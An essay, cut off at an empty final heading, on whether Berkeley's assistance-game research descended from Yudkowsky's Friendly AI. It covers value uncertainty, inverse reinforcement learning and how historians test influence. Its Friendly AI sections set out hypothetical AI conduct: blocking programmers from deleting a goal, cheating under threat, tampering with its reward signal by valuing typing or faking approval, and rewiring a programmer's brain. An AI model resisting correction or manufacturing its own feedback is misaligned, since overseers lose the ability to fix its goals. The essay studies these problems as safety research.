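# Did assistance games descend from Friendly AI? Influence and independent invention in the idea of uncertain goals

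## The question and how influence can be tested

Value uncertainty is a design idea for artificial intelligence (AI) in which the machine has a probability distribution over what it should pursue and learns more about this from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who worked outside the universities, proposed a version in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document on how to build advanced AI that acts for human benefit. According to the summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the AI's goals "take the form of hypotheses about Friendliness". These hypotheses can be wrong, and the AI treats what its programmers tell it as information about them. In 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California at Berkeley,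 presented another version. It defined a game in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The four and their colleagues published related models over the following year.

The similarity raises the question of whether the Berkeley work descended from Yudkowsky's or whether its authors reached the idea independently, through their own earlier research on inferring goals from behaviour.

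### Goals, rewards and Bayesian updating

AI researchers usually write a machine's goal as a function. A reward function gives each step the machine takes a number for how good that action is in that state of the world. The machine then looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted. A utility function, an older notion from economics and decision theory, gives a number to a whole outcome. Somebody normally has to write either function down, and the machine pursues what they wrote.

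People often specify a machine's objective badly. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow from the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. The robot does this without any malfunction. Their paper opens with a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. If we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interference matters because the owner of a vacuum robot can unplug it, so a wrong reward function wastes only an afternoon. Wiener had in mind machines that nobody can unplug in time. A more capable machine is also better at finding any loophole its designer left.

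Value uncertainty is one response, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the vacuum robot gives 80% probability to the reward function its designer wrote, which counts dirt collected, and 20% to an alternative, which counts how clean the floor is. It empties its dust bag on the carpet to start again, and the owner shouts at it. Say that an owner who wanted dirt collected would shout 5% of the time, and an owner who wanted a clean floor 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then rescales so that the results sum to one:

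P(clean floor | shout) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

Suppose dumping and re-cleaning is worth +10 under the written reward function and −10 under the alternative, and leaving the floor alone is worth 0 under both. Before the shout, the expected value of dumping is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After the shout, it is about −6.4, so the robot leaves the floor alone.

Now give the written reward function a probability of 1. The alternative starts at 0, and 0 times anything is 0, so no amount of shouting changes the robot's plans. A robot that is certain of its goal can learn that its owner is upset; it has no way to learn that the goal is wrong. (The 5% and the 90% are themselves assumptions about how people behave. A robot with bad assumptions there would draw the wrong lesson from the shout.)

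### The problem, the solution idea and the formal model

Three things could have passed from Yudkowsky to Berkeley, and showing that the two bodies of work share one of them does not show that they share the others. The first is the problem that a capable machine with a wrong goal is dangerous. The second is the idea for a solution, which is to make the goal uncertain and have the machine learn it from people. The third is the formal model, which in the Berkeley paper is a two-player game with a set of possible reward parameters, a prior probability over them, and a definition of the best pair of policies for the human and the robot.

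These may well have different histories. Many people recognized the problem before 2001. Besides Wiener, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention King Midas, and they add that the problem is not unique to machines. Economists study it as the principal–agent problem, in which an employee responds to the incentives an employer sets instead of to what the employer wanted. A researcher in 2016 could have known all this for years without reading Yudkowsky, and still have begun to take it seriously only because people around Yudkowsky kept insisting on it.

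One part of the model, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), cannot have come from *Creating Friendly AI*. IRL means inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing from its observed behaviour. The earliest work on it that the Berkeley authors cite is by Russell himself and dates from 1998, three years before *Creating Friendly AI*.

But the solution idea requires more than IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee should not start to want coffee itself. They give the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and leave it unsure what that reward is. The inferred reward function was only an output of the analysis in the IRL of 1998, but by the game of 2016 it had become what the robot is uncertain about while it acts for someone. If anything other than the problem came from Yudkowsky, it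 most likely entered with this change.

### Three hypotheses

Descent means that the later idea was taken, directly or through others, from the earlier one. The Berkeley researchers need not have read the 2001 text, because Yudkowsky went on writing and other people developed his ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Any book, talk or conversation from this Friendly AI line could have brought the idea of uncertain goals to Berkeley. The case for descent starts from the fact that Friendly AI came first and had a similar core idea. If there was descent, we would expect to find a contact or a text from before 2016 that conveyed uncertain goals in particular, and ideally some detail in the Berkeley papers that makes little sense without that source.

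Independent invention means that researchers would have reached the later idea without the earlier one. The argument for it is that Russell and his colleagues already had the concepts it required. Someone who has spent years working on how to infer reward functions will eventually ask what a robot should do with the result, and someone trained in decision-making under partial information will naturally treat an unknown reward as another hidden variable. If the idea was invented independently, we would expect to find intermediate work within academic AI and an ordinary source there for each part of the model.

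In a mixed history, the Friendly AI line would have persuaded some academics that wrong goals in capable machines were worth studying, but those academics would have developed their solution with tools from their own field. Their papers would then cite the Friendly AI line on the danger and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the method.

The same idea can meet the definitions of both descent and independent invention, because descent concerns what happened and independent invention concerns what would have happened otherwise. For example, a person may hear an idea at a workshop a year before they would have worked it out themselves. Evidence that an idea was "in the air" therefore supports independent invention but is only weak evidence against descent.

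### Skinner's conditions

The historian of political thought Quentin Skinner argued in *The Limits of Historical Explanations* (1966) that historians of ideas can rarely support their frequent claims of influence. His paper yields three demanding conditions for such a claim. The later thinker's work must share the features that give the earlier thinker's work its characteristic form, not just loosely resemble it. The historian must rule out other possible sources for those features. And the likeness must be too strong to be due to chance.

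Skinner's running example is the claim that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke. A historian might show that Locke owned Hobbes's books, had read them and talked about him. A sceptic can still reply that the likeness is accidental, and nobody can check what Locke would have written without Hobbes. Skinner thought the vaguer claim that Hobbes influenced Locke's general outlook was even weaker, because many other writers shared that outlook, which leaves no reason to single out Hobbes. He concluded that such claims can be no better than "a bet or guess". In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of the habit of tracing influences, the Finnish historian Markku Hyrkkänen likewise holds that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove.

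Meeting the condition about chance does not rule out independent invention, because two able people who face the same problem and both know probability theory may arrive at the same answer without it being a coincidence. Skinner also recognized that similar situations and interests tend to produce similar language and similar lines of effort. So a match between Yudkowsky and Berkeley that looks improbable is evidence of descent only to the extent that the shared problem and mathematics do not explain it.

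Skinner requires proof, and by that standard the question probably has no answer. Some answers are still more probable than others, and historians can compare them using Bayes' rule, which weighs a piece of evidence by how much likelier it is under one hypothesis than under its rivals. A Berkeley paper that cites Yudkowsky on the danger of wrong goals is about as likely under the mixed history as under descent, so it doesn't help us choose between them. A dated notebook in which a Berkeley author copies the idea of uncertain goals from Yudkowsky and starts to formalise it would be strong evidence for descent, because it would be very hard to explain any other way.

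### Merton on multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), thought it was close to normal for two groups to have the same idea separately. He used the word "multiples" for discoveries that scientists make independently of one another, including cases where a scientist finds something that another person, unknown to him, had found years before. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiples in 1922. Familiar examples include natural selection and the telephone, both of which appear in Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* Merton offered an explanation that, he noted, scholars had themselves been rediscovering for centuries. He argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the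 problem.

He had put it more strongly two years earlier in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that it is the ones made only once that need explaining. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

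Merton also warned against assuming that an idea is widely known because it has been published. Scientists have often published findings that nobody noticed until someone else rediscovered them. The publication of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 is therefore weak evidence that a Berkeley roboticist had heard of it by 2016.

This makes independent invention a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but does not establish it. The lists contain cases that historians had already judged independent, so they cannot show that a new case is independent. Merton admitted that the conditions for inevitability were still poorly identified, since we count the people who solved a problem and seldom know how many tried and failed. His account also offers a mechanism for the mixed history, because it includes attention among the ingredients of discovery. According to the Berkeley researchers' own review of earlier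 work, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir had placed an explicit prior on reward functions in 2007, so some of the tools were available nine years before the 2016 paper. If the change in between was that more academics cared about machines with wrong goals, then whoever made them care contributed to the result, even if nobody at Berkeley took any part of the solution from them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

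Dates can refute a claim of influence, as the date of Russell's IRL work does for one part of the model, but they cannot confirm one. Texts can show that two ideas are alike, but hindsight can make them look more alike than they are. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), Skinner warned that researchers' expectations can turn history into mythology. A reader who already knows the Berkeley game will be inclined to read a prior over reward functions into any sentence in the 2001 text that mentions a hypothesis about goals.

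Comparing the formalisms is most informative where each side had a free choice. Both use Bayes' rule, but so does everyone who reasons about uncertainty, so this is almost no evidence of influence. A shared arbitrary detail would be stronger evidence. Even a shared mistake would not be decisive, since Merton remarks that scientists have sometimes arrived at errors independently. A poor match does not rule out descent either, since Skinner points out that a writer's influence may start from a chance remark, or from somebody's misunderstanding of one.

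A citation shows that an author knew of a work by the time of publication and was willing to say so, but not what the author took from it or whether they read it before having the idea. A missing citation is even weaker evidence about influence. Skinner thought the record especially poor where people are solving puzzles, as scientists do, because a writer who succeeds leaves evidence mainly of how he corrected earlier mistakes and little of what helped him.

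Participants' own accounts of influence can be unreliable. Skinner doubted even admissions of influence, since a person may name a fashionable source to hide a duller one, or may have picked up the idea from an intermediary. Denials can also be wrong. Merton cites Ernest Jones, who wrote in his biography of Sigmund Freud that Freud was never interested in questions of priority; Merton and Elinor Barber counted more than 150 occasions on which he was. Freud himself reported that many of his apparently new ideas had turned out to have sources he had read and forgotten. He could find no such source for the key to his theory of dreams, and then learned that the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus had reached the same point independently. Someone who honestly says "I thought of it myself" may therefore have invented the idea independently or forgotten reading it.

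Records of contact are easier to check than memories. They show whether and when an idea could have passed from one side to the other. For example, a conversation could have shaped a 2016 paper if it took place in 2014, but not if it took place in 2017. The records seldom include what anyone said. What each side later wrote about the other's version is the weakest evidence of the idea's origin, because it was written afterward and because people with credit at stake have reasons to describe two ideas as more or less similar than they are.

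## Uncertain goals in Friendly AI writing, 2001 to 2004

The idea of uncertain goals was public by 18 April 2001, when Yudkowsky's email *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) offered a draft on Friendly AI for comment. He had begun the draft the previous September as a short supplement to a longer paper. The draft included a chapter on "external reference semantics", his name for the design in which an AI treats its goals as hypotheses. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, published version 1.0 on 15 June.

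In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted an AI that could recover from its programmers' mistakes, including mistakes about what its goals should be. Any competent goal-directed system can correct some mistakes by itself, because it drops a means once it learns that the means does not lead to its end. The hard case is a mistake in what he called a supergoal, a goal the AI pursues for its own sake.

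### Why an AI that is certain of its goals resists correction

Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and a programmer tries to delete G3. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three goals if it stops the programmer, but only for G1 and G2 if it doesn't. It judges both futures by the goals it has now. The first future fulfils all three and the second only two, so the AI blocks the deletion.

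The AI only has to be certain of its goals and able to foresee what the edit would do to reach this conclusion. It needs no survival instinct or resentment. Yudkowsky admitted an exception in a footnote. If somebody threatened to destroy an AI unless it changed its goals, giving in could be rational, though he thought cheating would be even more rational if the AI expected to get away with it.

The same AI would not defend a subgoal in this way. If it pursues S1 only because it believes that S1 leads to G1, it has no reason to drop S1 today. But it can foresee that evidence against the link may arrive, and it expects such evidence only if S1 really is useless. So it approves in advance of dropping S1 if that evidence arrives, because protecting S1 from the evidence would harm G1. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make supergoals uncertain too, so that the AI would have the same reason to leave them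 open to correction.

### Goals as hypotheses

Under external reference semantics, the AI's current supergoals approximate Friendliness, an ideal that exists apart from the AI's description of it. The AI lets programmers change its description because the description may be wrong. Yudkowsky thought the alternative, placing a goal of obeying programmers above the AI's other goals, would fail. He illustrated this with a comic dialogue in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects that he meant something else, the AI concludes that its real goal must be to maximise his satisfaction with its goal system, and offers to rewire his brain.

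Much depends, then, on what exactly the AI takes itself to be pursuing, and Yudkowsky compared three possibilities.

- **The content of its concept of Friendliness, whatever that content is.** The AI can then succeed by replacing the content with something easier. Yudkowsky called this a wireheading error, meaning that an indicator of success has taken the place of success.
- **A fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's volitions.** The AI gains nothing by changing the description, since a future with a different one would not satisfy the present one. For the same reason it fights off improvements by its programmers, as in the example of the three supergoals.
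- **The thing that the description is about.** The AI treats its description as probably correct, at 92% in his example. It accepts what programmers tell it as information about Friendliness. It also has no motive to tamper with its own concept, because this would change Friendliness no more than editing its concept of the sky would change the colour of the sky.

Yudkowsky thought this made sense as long as the term "Friendliness" had some definition connected to the physical world, for example through whatever causes the programmers to say what they say. Friendliness did not have to be a physical object itself.

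### Programmers' statements as evidence

Like the vacuum robot that hears its owner shout, the AI needs assumptions about how people's words depend on the truth. Yudkowsky gave an example with 100,000 possible worlds, in 90,000 of which some action or event X is Friendly. The AI assumes that programmers are fairly talkative and nearly always right.

| | Programmer says "X is Friendly" | Programmer says "X is unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing | Total |
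|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the AI hears "X is Friendly", only the 72,100 worlds in that column remain possible, and the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90% to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. If it hears "X is unFriendly", the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.90%. A single remark can reverse the AI's initial view of X because the AI thinks a programmer would call a Friendly thing unFriendly only once in 10,000 cases.

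If the programmers say nothing, that is also evidence: 18,891 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in 17,991 of them, so the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90% to 95.24%. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence of assuming that programmers are quicker to remark on something bad.

The same scheme keeps the AI from equating Friendliness with pleasing its users. He imagined a data-mining program that fulfils requests because it is 98% confident that this leads to Friendliness. A happy user can press a button to tell the program that it has fulfilled his request. Even then, a programmer can type in that the program has been unFriendly. After enough such cases, the program might learn an exception, such as not fulfilling requests from Saddam Hussein.

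### Why the AI should want to keep learning

If a possible future has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, then the future has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of really being Friendly. (Strictly this is a minimum, since a future might turn out Friendly even though the description was wrong.)

An AI's doubt about its description of Friendliness makes no difference to most of its decisions. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that the description is correct, and is choosing between a future with a 90% chance of fitting it and another with an 80% chance. Multiplying by 0.9 lowers these figures to 81% and 72%, but the AI still prefers the first future. Yudkowsky said that the uncertainty "cancels out" of such choices. It does not cancel out when one of the options would cut the AI off from further information about Friendliness.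 An AI that can still learn may discover what is wrong with its description and act better afterward, but it will keep the error if it silences its programmers. Losing access to the information is therefore undesirable, even though the AI has no idea how its description might be wrong.

He described two ways for an AI to reach this conclusion. A sophisticated AI could reason that asking the programmers is a good method whatever Friendliness turns out to be. A simpler one could consider each case separately. If Friendliness is X, it has a 90% chance of choosing X if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The chances of choosing Y are the same if Friendliness is Y, so the AI can decide to ask before it knows which case it is in. In the last version of the comic dialogue, the AI stops to check before it transforms anything. It reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm if it has understood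 correctly, but obliterating the Midwest would do great harm if it has not.

This motive to ask is what decision theory calls the value of information, applied to the AI's own goals. The Berkeley researchers' off-switch theorem later relied on a related calculation. The motive weakens as the AI becomes more certain. An AI that is 99% sure of its description has much less to gain from asking than one that is 90% sure, and an AI that is completely sure is in the same position as the one with three fixed supergoals.

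### The limits that Yudkowsky recognized

Yudkowsky wrote that probabilistic supergoals in isolation "are not safe", because they would probably turn into proxies for whatever events adjust the probabilities. If typing on a keyboard changes the probabilities, the AI may come to value the typing itself. Whatever is typed is then correct by definition, and the AI has the original problem again.

He also warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. A designer could give an AI several goals of different strengths and let certain events raise or lower those strengths. From the outside, this AI could look just like one with uncertain goals, but an example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an AI assigns 0.7 to goal G and 0.3 to goal H. Action A is worth 10 under G and 0 under H, and action B is worth 0 under G and 10 under H. Without further input, the AI chooses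 A, which it values at 0.7 × 10 = 7. Now its programmers offer to tell it which goal is right, and it expects them to name G 70% of the time.

If the numbers are probabilities and the programmers are reliable, listening is worth 10, because the AI will always end up taking the right action. If the numbers are strengths, the AI cares about G more than H. If the programmers convert it to H, it will choose B, which is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3 by its current goals. Listening is then worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8, less than the 7 it expects without listening, so this AI would prefer that the programmers kept quiet. Only the first AI has a reason to accept correction, even though both have the same numbers and the same events change them.

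Yudkowsky called the next difficulty, which is circular, the "crisis of Bayesian affirmation". The AI treats programmers' statements as strong evidence because it believes programmers know about Friendliness, and a young AI believes this because the programmers typed it in. Yudkowsky thought the circle harmless as long as the programmers are reliable, but it limits how far the AI can trust them. Untrustworthy programmers would also say they were trustworthy, so the assurance cannot remove any doubt the AI has for independent reasons. He imagined a mature AI that reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers have vastly overstated their confidence in everything. From then on, their word alone can never make it more than 99.8% confident in anything. This limit is lower than the 99.86% confidence the AI reached in the example with 100,000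 worlds.

Honest errors by the programmers would do limited damage, since being wrong about one question doesn't necessarily mean they are wrong about the next. A deliberate lie would be much worse, especially if the AI caught them telling further lies to support it. The AI would have to suspect everything they had told it, including the methods they had taught it for detecting errors. So Yudkowsky insisted that programmers must not exaggerate their confidence, even to make the AI safer.

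Yudkowsky also asked where the programmers' own knowledge comes from. In his example, programmers tell a traffic-control AI, one vehicle at a time, that each should go to its destination at 40 miles per hour. Vehicle 4,145 appears just after a falling refrigerator has hit all the programmers. If the AI sees a 10% chance that its goal stays the same over time and a 10% chance that the programmers would have said 40, it has a 1% reason to send the vehicle off at 40, which is enough if it has no reason to do anything else. He added that a real Friendly AI might have rules against acting on such thin reasoning. The AI has begun to form its own expectations about the goal, and to decide how far to trust them, it needs to know what the programmers' statements are based on. External reference semantics does not specify this. Yudkowsky added two further layers to the design. "Shaper/anchor semantics"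 deals with the causes behind people's moral judgements, and "causal validity semantics" was meant to let the AI recover from errors in the design itself.

External reference semantics was part of a plan for an AI that could improve on its programmers' morality. In the email *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) rejected comparisons of Friendly AI with commanding a human or building a tool. He thought it was closer to creating your personal philosophy, though he distrusted that analogy too.

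### Hibbard's trained emotions

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison also proposed that machines should learn their values from people. He rejected laws like Isaac Asimov's, which forbid robots to harm people, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes. He wanted machines to have emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

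Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children. But once the engineers have hard-wired the recognizer, the machine cannot detect errors in it. The machine pursues a fixed description in Yudkowsky's sense, although it learned the description from people.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this for years. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) attacked the institute's documents, including *Creating Friendly AI*, for neglecting politics. In an email a week later, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) wrote that safety depended on the AI's values and on the character of its teachers, whom he wanted screened like people who control major weapons. Yudkowsky had designed for the possibility that the teachers were wrong. Yudkowsky's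 objection to the trained recognizer, preserved in another email Hibbard sent that month, was that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy it. The system would seem to work until the AI could replace people with mannequins.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligence would not be fooled by something that any person can recognize, and that he had already given up hard-wired recognition in a 2004 paper. In that paper he wanted the AI to keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. In their exchange later that month, in Hibbard's *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling human. He doubted that it would put them in different categories, since its training examples might fit a category that includes both.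 Hibbard answered that people constantly agree on categories, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human consensus if its reinforcement depended on agreeing with humans.

Yudkowsky seems right that a machine can detect a difference without its goals depending on that difference. Hibbard's revision helps with smiley faces, but the machine still seeks signs of agreement, and Yudkowsky suggested that it might build tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" External reference semantics addresses this problem, at least on paper. Under it, a programmer's remark is evidence of Friendliness because the programmer's knowledge caused it, so a remark the AI manufactured is not evidence. But this depends on the AI having correct beliefs about what causes what, and in the 2001 design it first gets those beliefs from the programmers.

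Hibbard's column mentions neither Yudkowsky nor his institute. Hibbard and Yudkowsky both proposed in the same year that machines should learn their values from humans, which suggests that this part of the idea was easy to think of. The more distinctive part of Yudkowsky's version is that it treats people's reactions as evidence about the goal, not as the reward itself. Hibbard's critique also shows that, within two years of publication, at least one academic had read *Creating Friendly AI* closely enough to dispute it.

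### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky remarked that his argument about categories leads to the further question of what happens if the person who chose the training examples would have chosen differently after learning more or thinking faster. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already based a new goal for the AI on that question. Yudkowsky presented coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an update to the part of his theory that defines Friendliness, and left out the technical side.

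Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky described Fred's decision as being for box A but his volition as being for box B, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to humanity as a whole. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It acts only where the resulting wishes agree.

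CEV kept the external referent. The AI can be wrong about what humanity would want under these conditions, and Yudkowsky hoped to pose the question so that "simple Bayesian intelligence suffices" to approximate the answer. But the AI could no longer rely on asking the programmers, who knew about Friendliness in the 2001 proposal but had no special knowledge in the 2004 one. Fred's case shows that asking people is not enough, since he will ask for the wrong box. The AI would have to infer volitions from detailed models of people's minds.

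The uncertainty changed as well. Yudkowsky used three measures, which he called ad hoc:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self.

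Some spread is ordinary ignorance, which more information would reduce. Some comes from quantum randomness or from decisions people have not yet made, and asking more questions will not remove it. In those cases he wanted the AI to leave people's options open and wait. He did not think the AI would need to predict individuals exactly. Being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposition could be enough to act on.

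When spread and muddle grow too large, a young Friendly AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. This is more cautious than the traffic AI of 2001, which would move a vehicle on a 1% chance that doing so was desirable, unless a separate rule prevented it. Yudkowsky also proposed that doubt should weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Before finishing the essay, he decided that rules like this might not belong in the AI's starting design.

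He considered giving the final check to a person, a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also halt the project at any time before its final, irrevocable start, but they must not adjust the result to suit themselves. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". The AI would also replace itself or shut down if humanity's extrapolated volition was against the whole scheme.

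### Yudkowsky's verdict on the 2001 text

In the CEV essay, Yudkowsky recalled that the earlier work began when he asked what would happen if the programmers did not get it right on the first try. He had realised that an AI maximising a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function. He therefore needed a "correctable utility function" that would stay correctable while the AI rewrote itself. He said he had not used those words in 2001 because he knew the mathematics but not the standard names, and had made up "silly names" of his own. An academic reader could therefore have looked through *Creating Friendly AI* without recognising a problem in decision theory.

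Yudkowsky added that his younger self had not got the theory right on his first try, "not even close", though he could see in it the foundations of extrapolated volition. He was harsher in June 2006, in an exchange that Hibbard preserved. Hibbard had said he was sure that Yudkowsky had not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky replied that some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held, but that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except possibly the section in which he had "rederived the Bayesian value of information, but that's standard".

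By 2006 Yudkowsky no longer recommended the 2001 design, so somebody who came to his work later is less likely to have learned of uncertain goals from *Creating Friendly AI* itself. The part he was most willing to keep was the reason for an uncertain AI to go on asking. By his own account, this was a textbook result that he had worked out again for himself, so the Berkeley researchers could have found it in the same textbooks.

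## Unknown rewards and preferences in AI and decision theory before 2014

The Berkeley researchers could also draw on their own field's work on unknown rewards, and two of them, Russell and Abbeel, had written some of it.

### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in July 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), Russell gave the observer measurements of what the agent does in various circumstances and what it senses, along with a model of its environment.

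A summary on the discussion site LessWrong lists Russell's reasons for wanting a solution. The scientific reason was that people and animals have no visible reward function, so anyone modeling them has to infer it from their behavior. The practical reason was that a machine learning a task from a demonstrator may do better if it first learns what the demonstrator wants. Neither reason involves a machine that is unsure of its own goals while it acts.

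Researchers outside AI had already studied related problems. Ramachandran and Amir mention that Kalman asked how to recover the objective function of a certain kind of control system, and that Boyd and colleagues solved this in 1994.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, gave three algorithms, two that require the agent's whole policy and one that needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. The main difficulty was what Ng and Russell called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing that an observer could see. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Russell had observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

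Ng and Russell first described the whole set of reward functions that would make the observed policy optimal. They then picked the one that best separated this policy from worse policies, which linear programming can do efficiently. They knew that the reward was uncertain, but a learner using their algorithms would end up with a single reward function and no representation of that uncertainty.

Abbeel and Ng wrote *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) because people often find it hard to write down a reward function. A good driver, for example, makes many trade-offs but could not say exactly how much weight each consideration gets. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.

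This assumption lets a learner do well without finding the weights. Suppose the features are minutes on the road and hard brakes, and the expert averages 20 minutes and one hard brake per trip. The expert's average reward is then 20w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the unknown weights. A learner that matches both averages earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to learn more about the reward or consult anyone. Abbeel and Ng had made ignorance of the reward harmless, which is useful for teaching a car to drive but leads away from the idea that ignorance itself could make a machine safer.

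### A probability distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir placed a prior on reward functions and treated the expert's actions as evidence, because a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state s1. Its usual action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 and s3 with probability 0.3 each. The agent may like s1, or it may like s2 or s3 and return to s1 to reach them.

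Bayes' rule then needs to know how likely each action is under each reward function R. Their answer was

P(action a in state s | R) ∝ exp(α · Q\*(s, a, R)),

where Q\* is the total reward the expert can expect from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, if R is the true reward function. The number α is the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. If one action is worth 1, another is worth 0 and α is 2, the expert picks the better one about 88% of the time. If α is 0, the expert chooses at random and the learner can infer nothing. The formula does the job of the 5% and the 90% that the vacuum robot needed before it could learn from its owner's shout.

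They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior. On random test problems with 10 to 1,000 states and slightly imperfect simulated experts, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards and produced better policies.

None of this work was about safety. A machine can use a probability distribution over someone's rewards to exploit that person as easily as to serve them. Ramachandran and Amir suggested, among other uses, a poker program that learns how a weak human opponent values money or certain hands, in order to play better against him.

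### Why the mean seemed to be enough

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner with a probability distribution over rewards can choose a policy by averaging the candidate reward functions and treating the average as the true one.

A fixed policy and the environment together determine how often the learner can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. If w is the list of these expected visits and R is the list of rewards, the value of the policy is w · R, each state's visits multiplied by its reward and summed. The rewards do not affect w, so the policy's expected value over all the candidate reward functions is w · E[R], where E[R] is the average reward function. The policy that is best for the average reward function therefore also has the highest expected value over the whole distribution.

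Before the shout, the vacuum robot valued dumping dirt at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Whenever it can learn nothing more, it behaves exactly like a robot that is certain the value is 6.

Suppose the robot can ask first, the owner always answers truthfully, and the delay reduces the reward by 1. The robot that is certain gets 6 without asking and 5 if it asks, since no answer could change its plan. The uncertain robot dumps the dirt if the owner approves and leaves the floor alone otherwise, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7, and it asks. Replacing the distribution with its mean would have removed the robot's only reason to ask.

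In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this replacement well known and point out that it assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward. The assumption suited Ramachandran and Amir, whose learner watches first and acts afterwards. But the theorem also gave anyone who knew it a defensible reason to ignore reward uncertainty in a machine that was already acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that much AI research did ignore this uncertainty. They used an extended form of the theorem for the part of their 2016 game in which the robot acts alone.

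Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that doubt about the goal "cancels out" unless a choice affects later learning. This follows from the same arithmetic, so the agreement is poor evidence of contact.

### Older work on information and uncertain preferences

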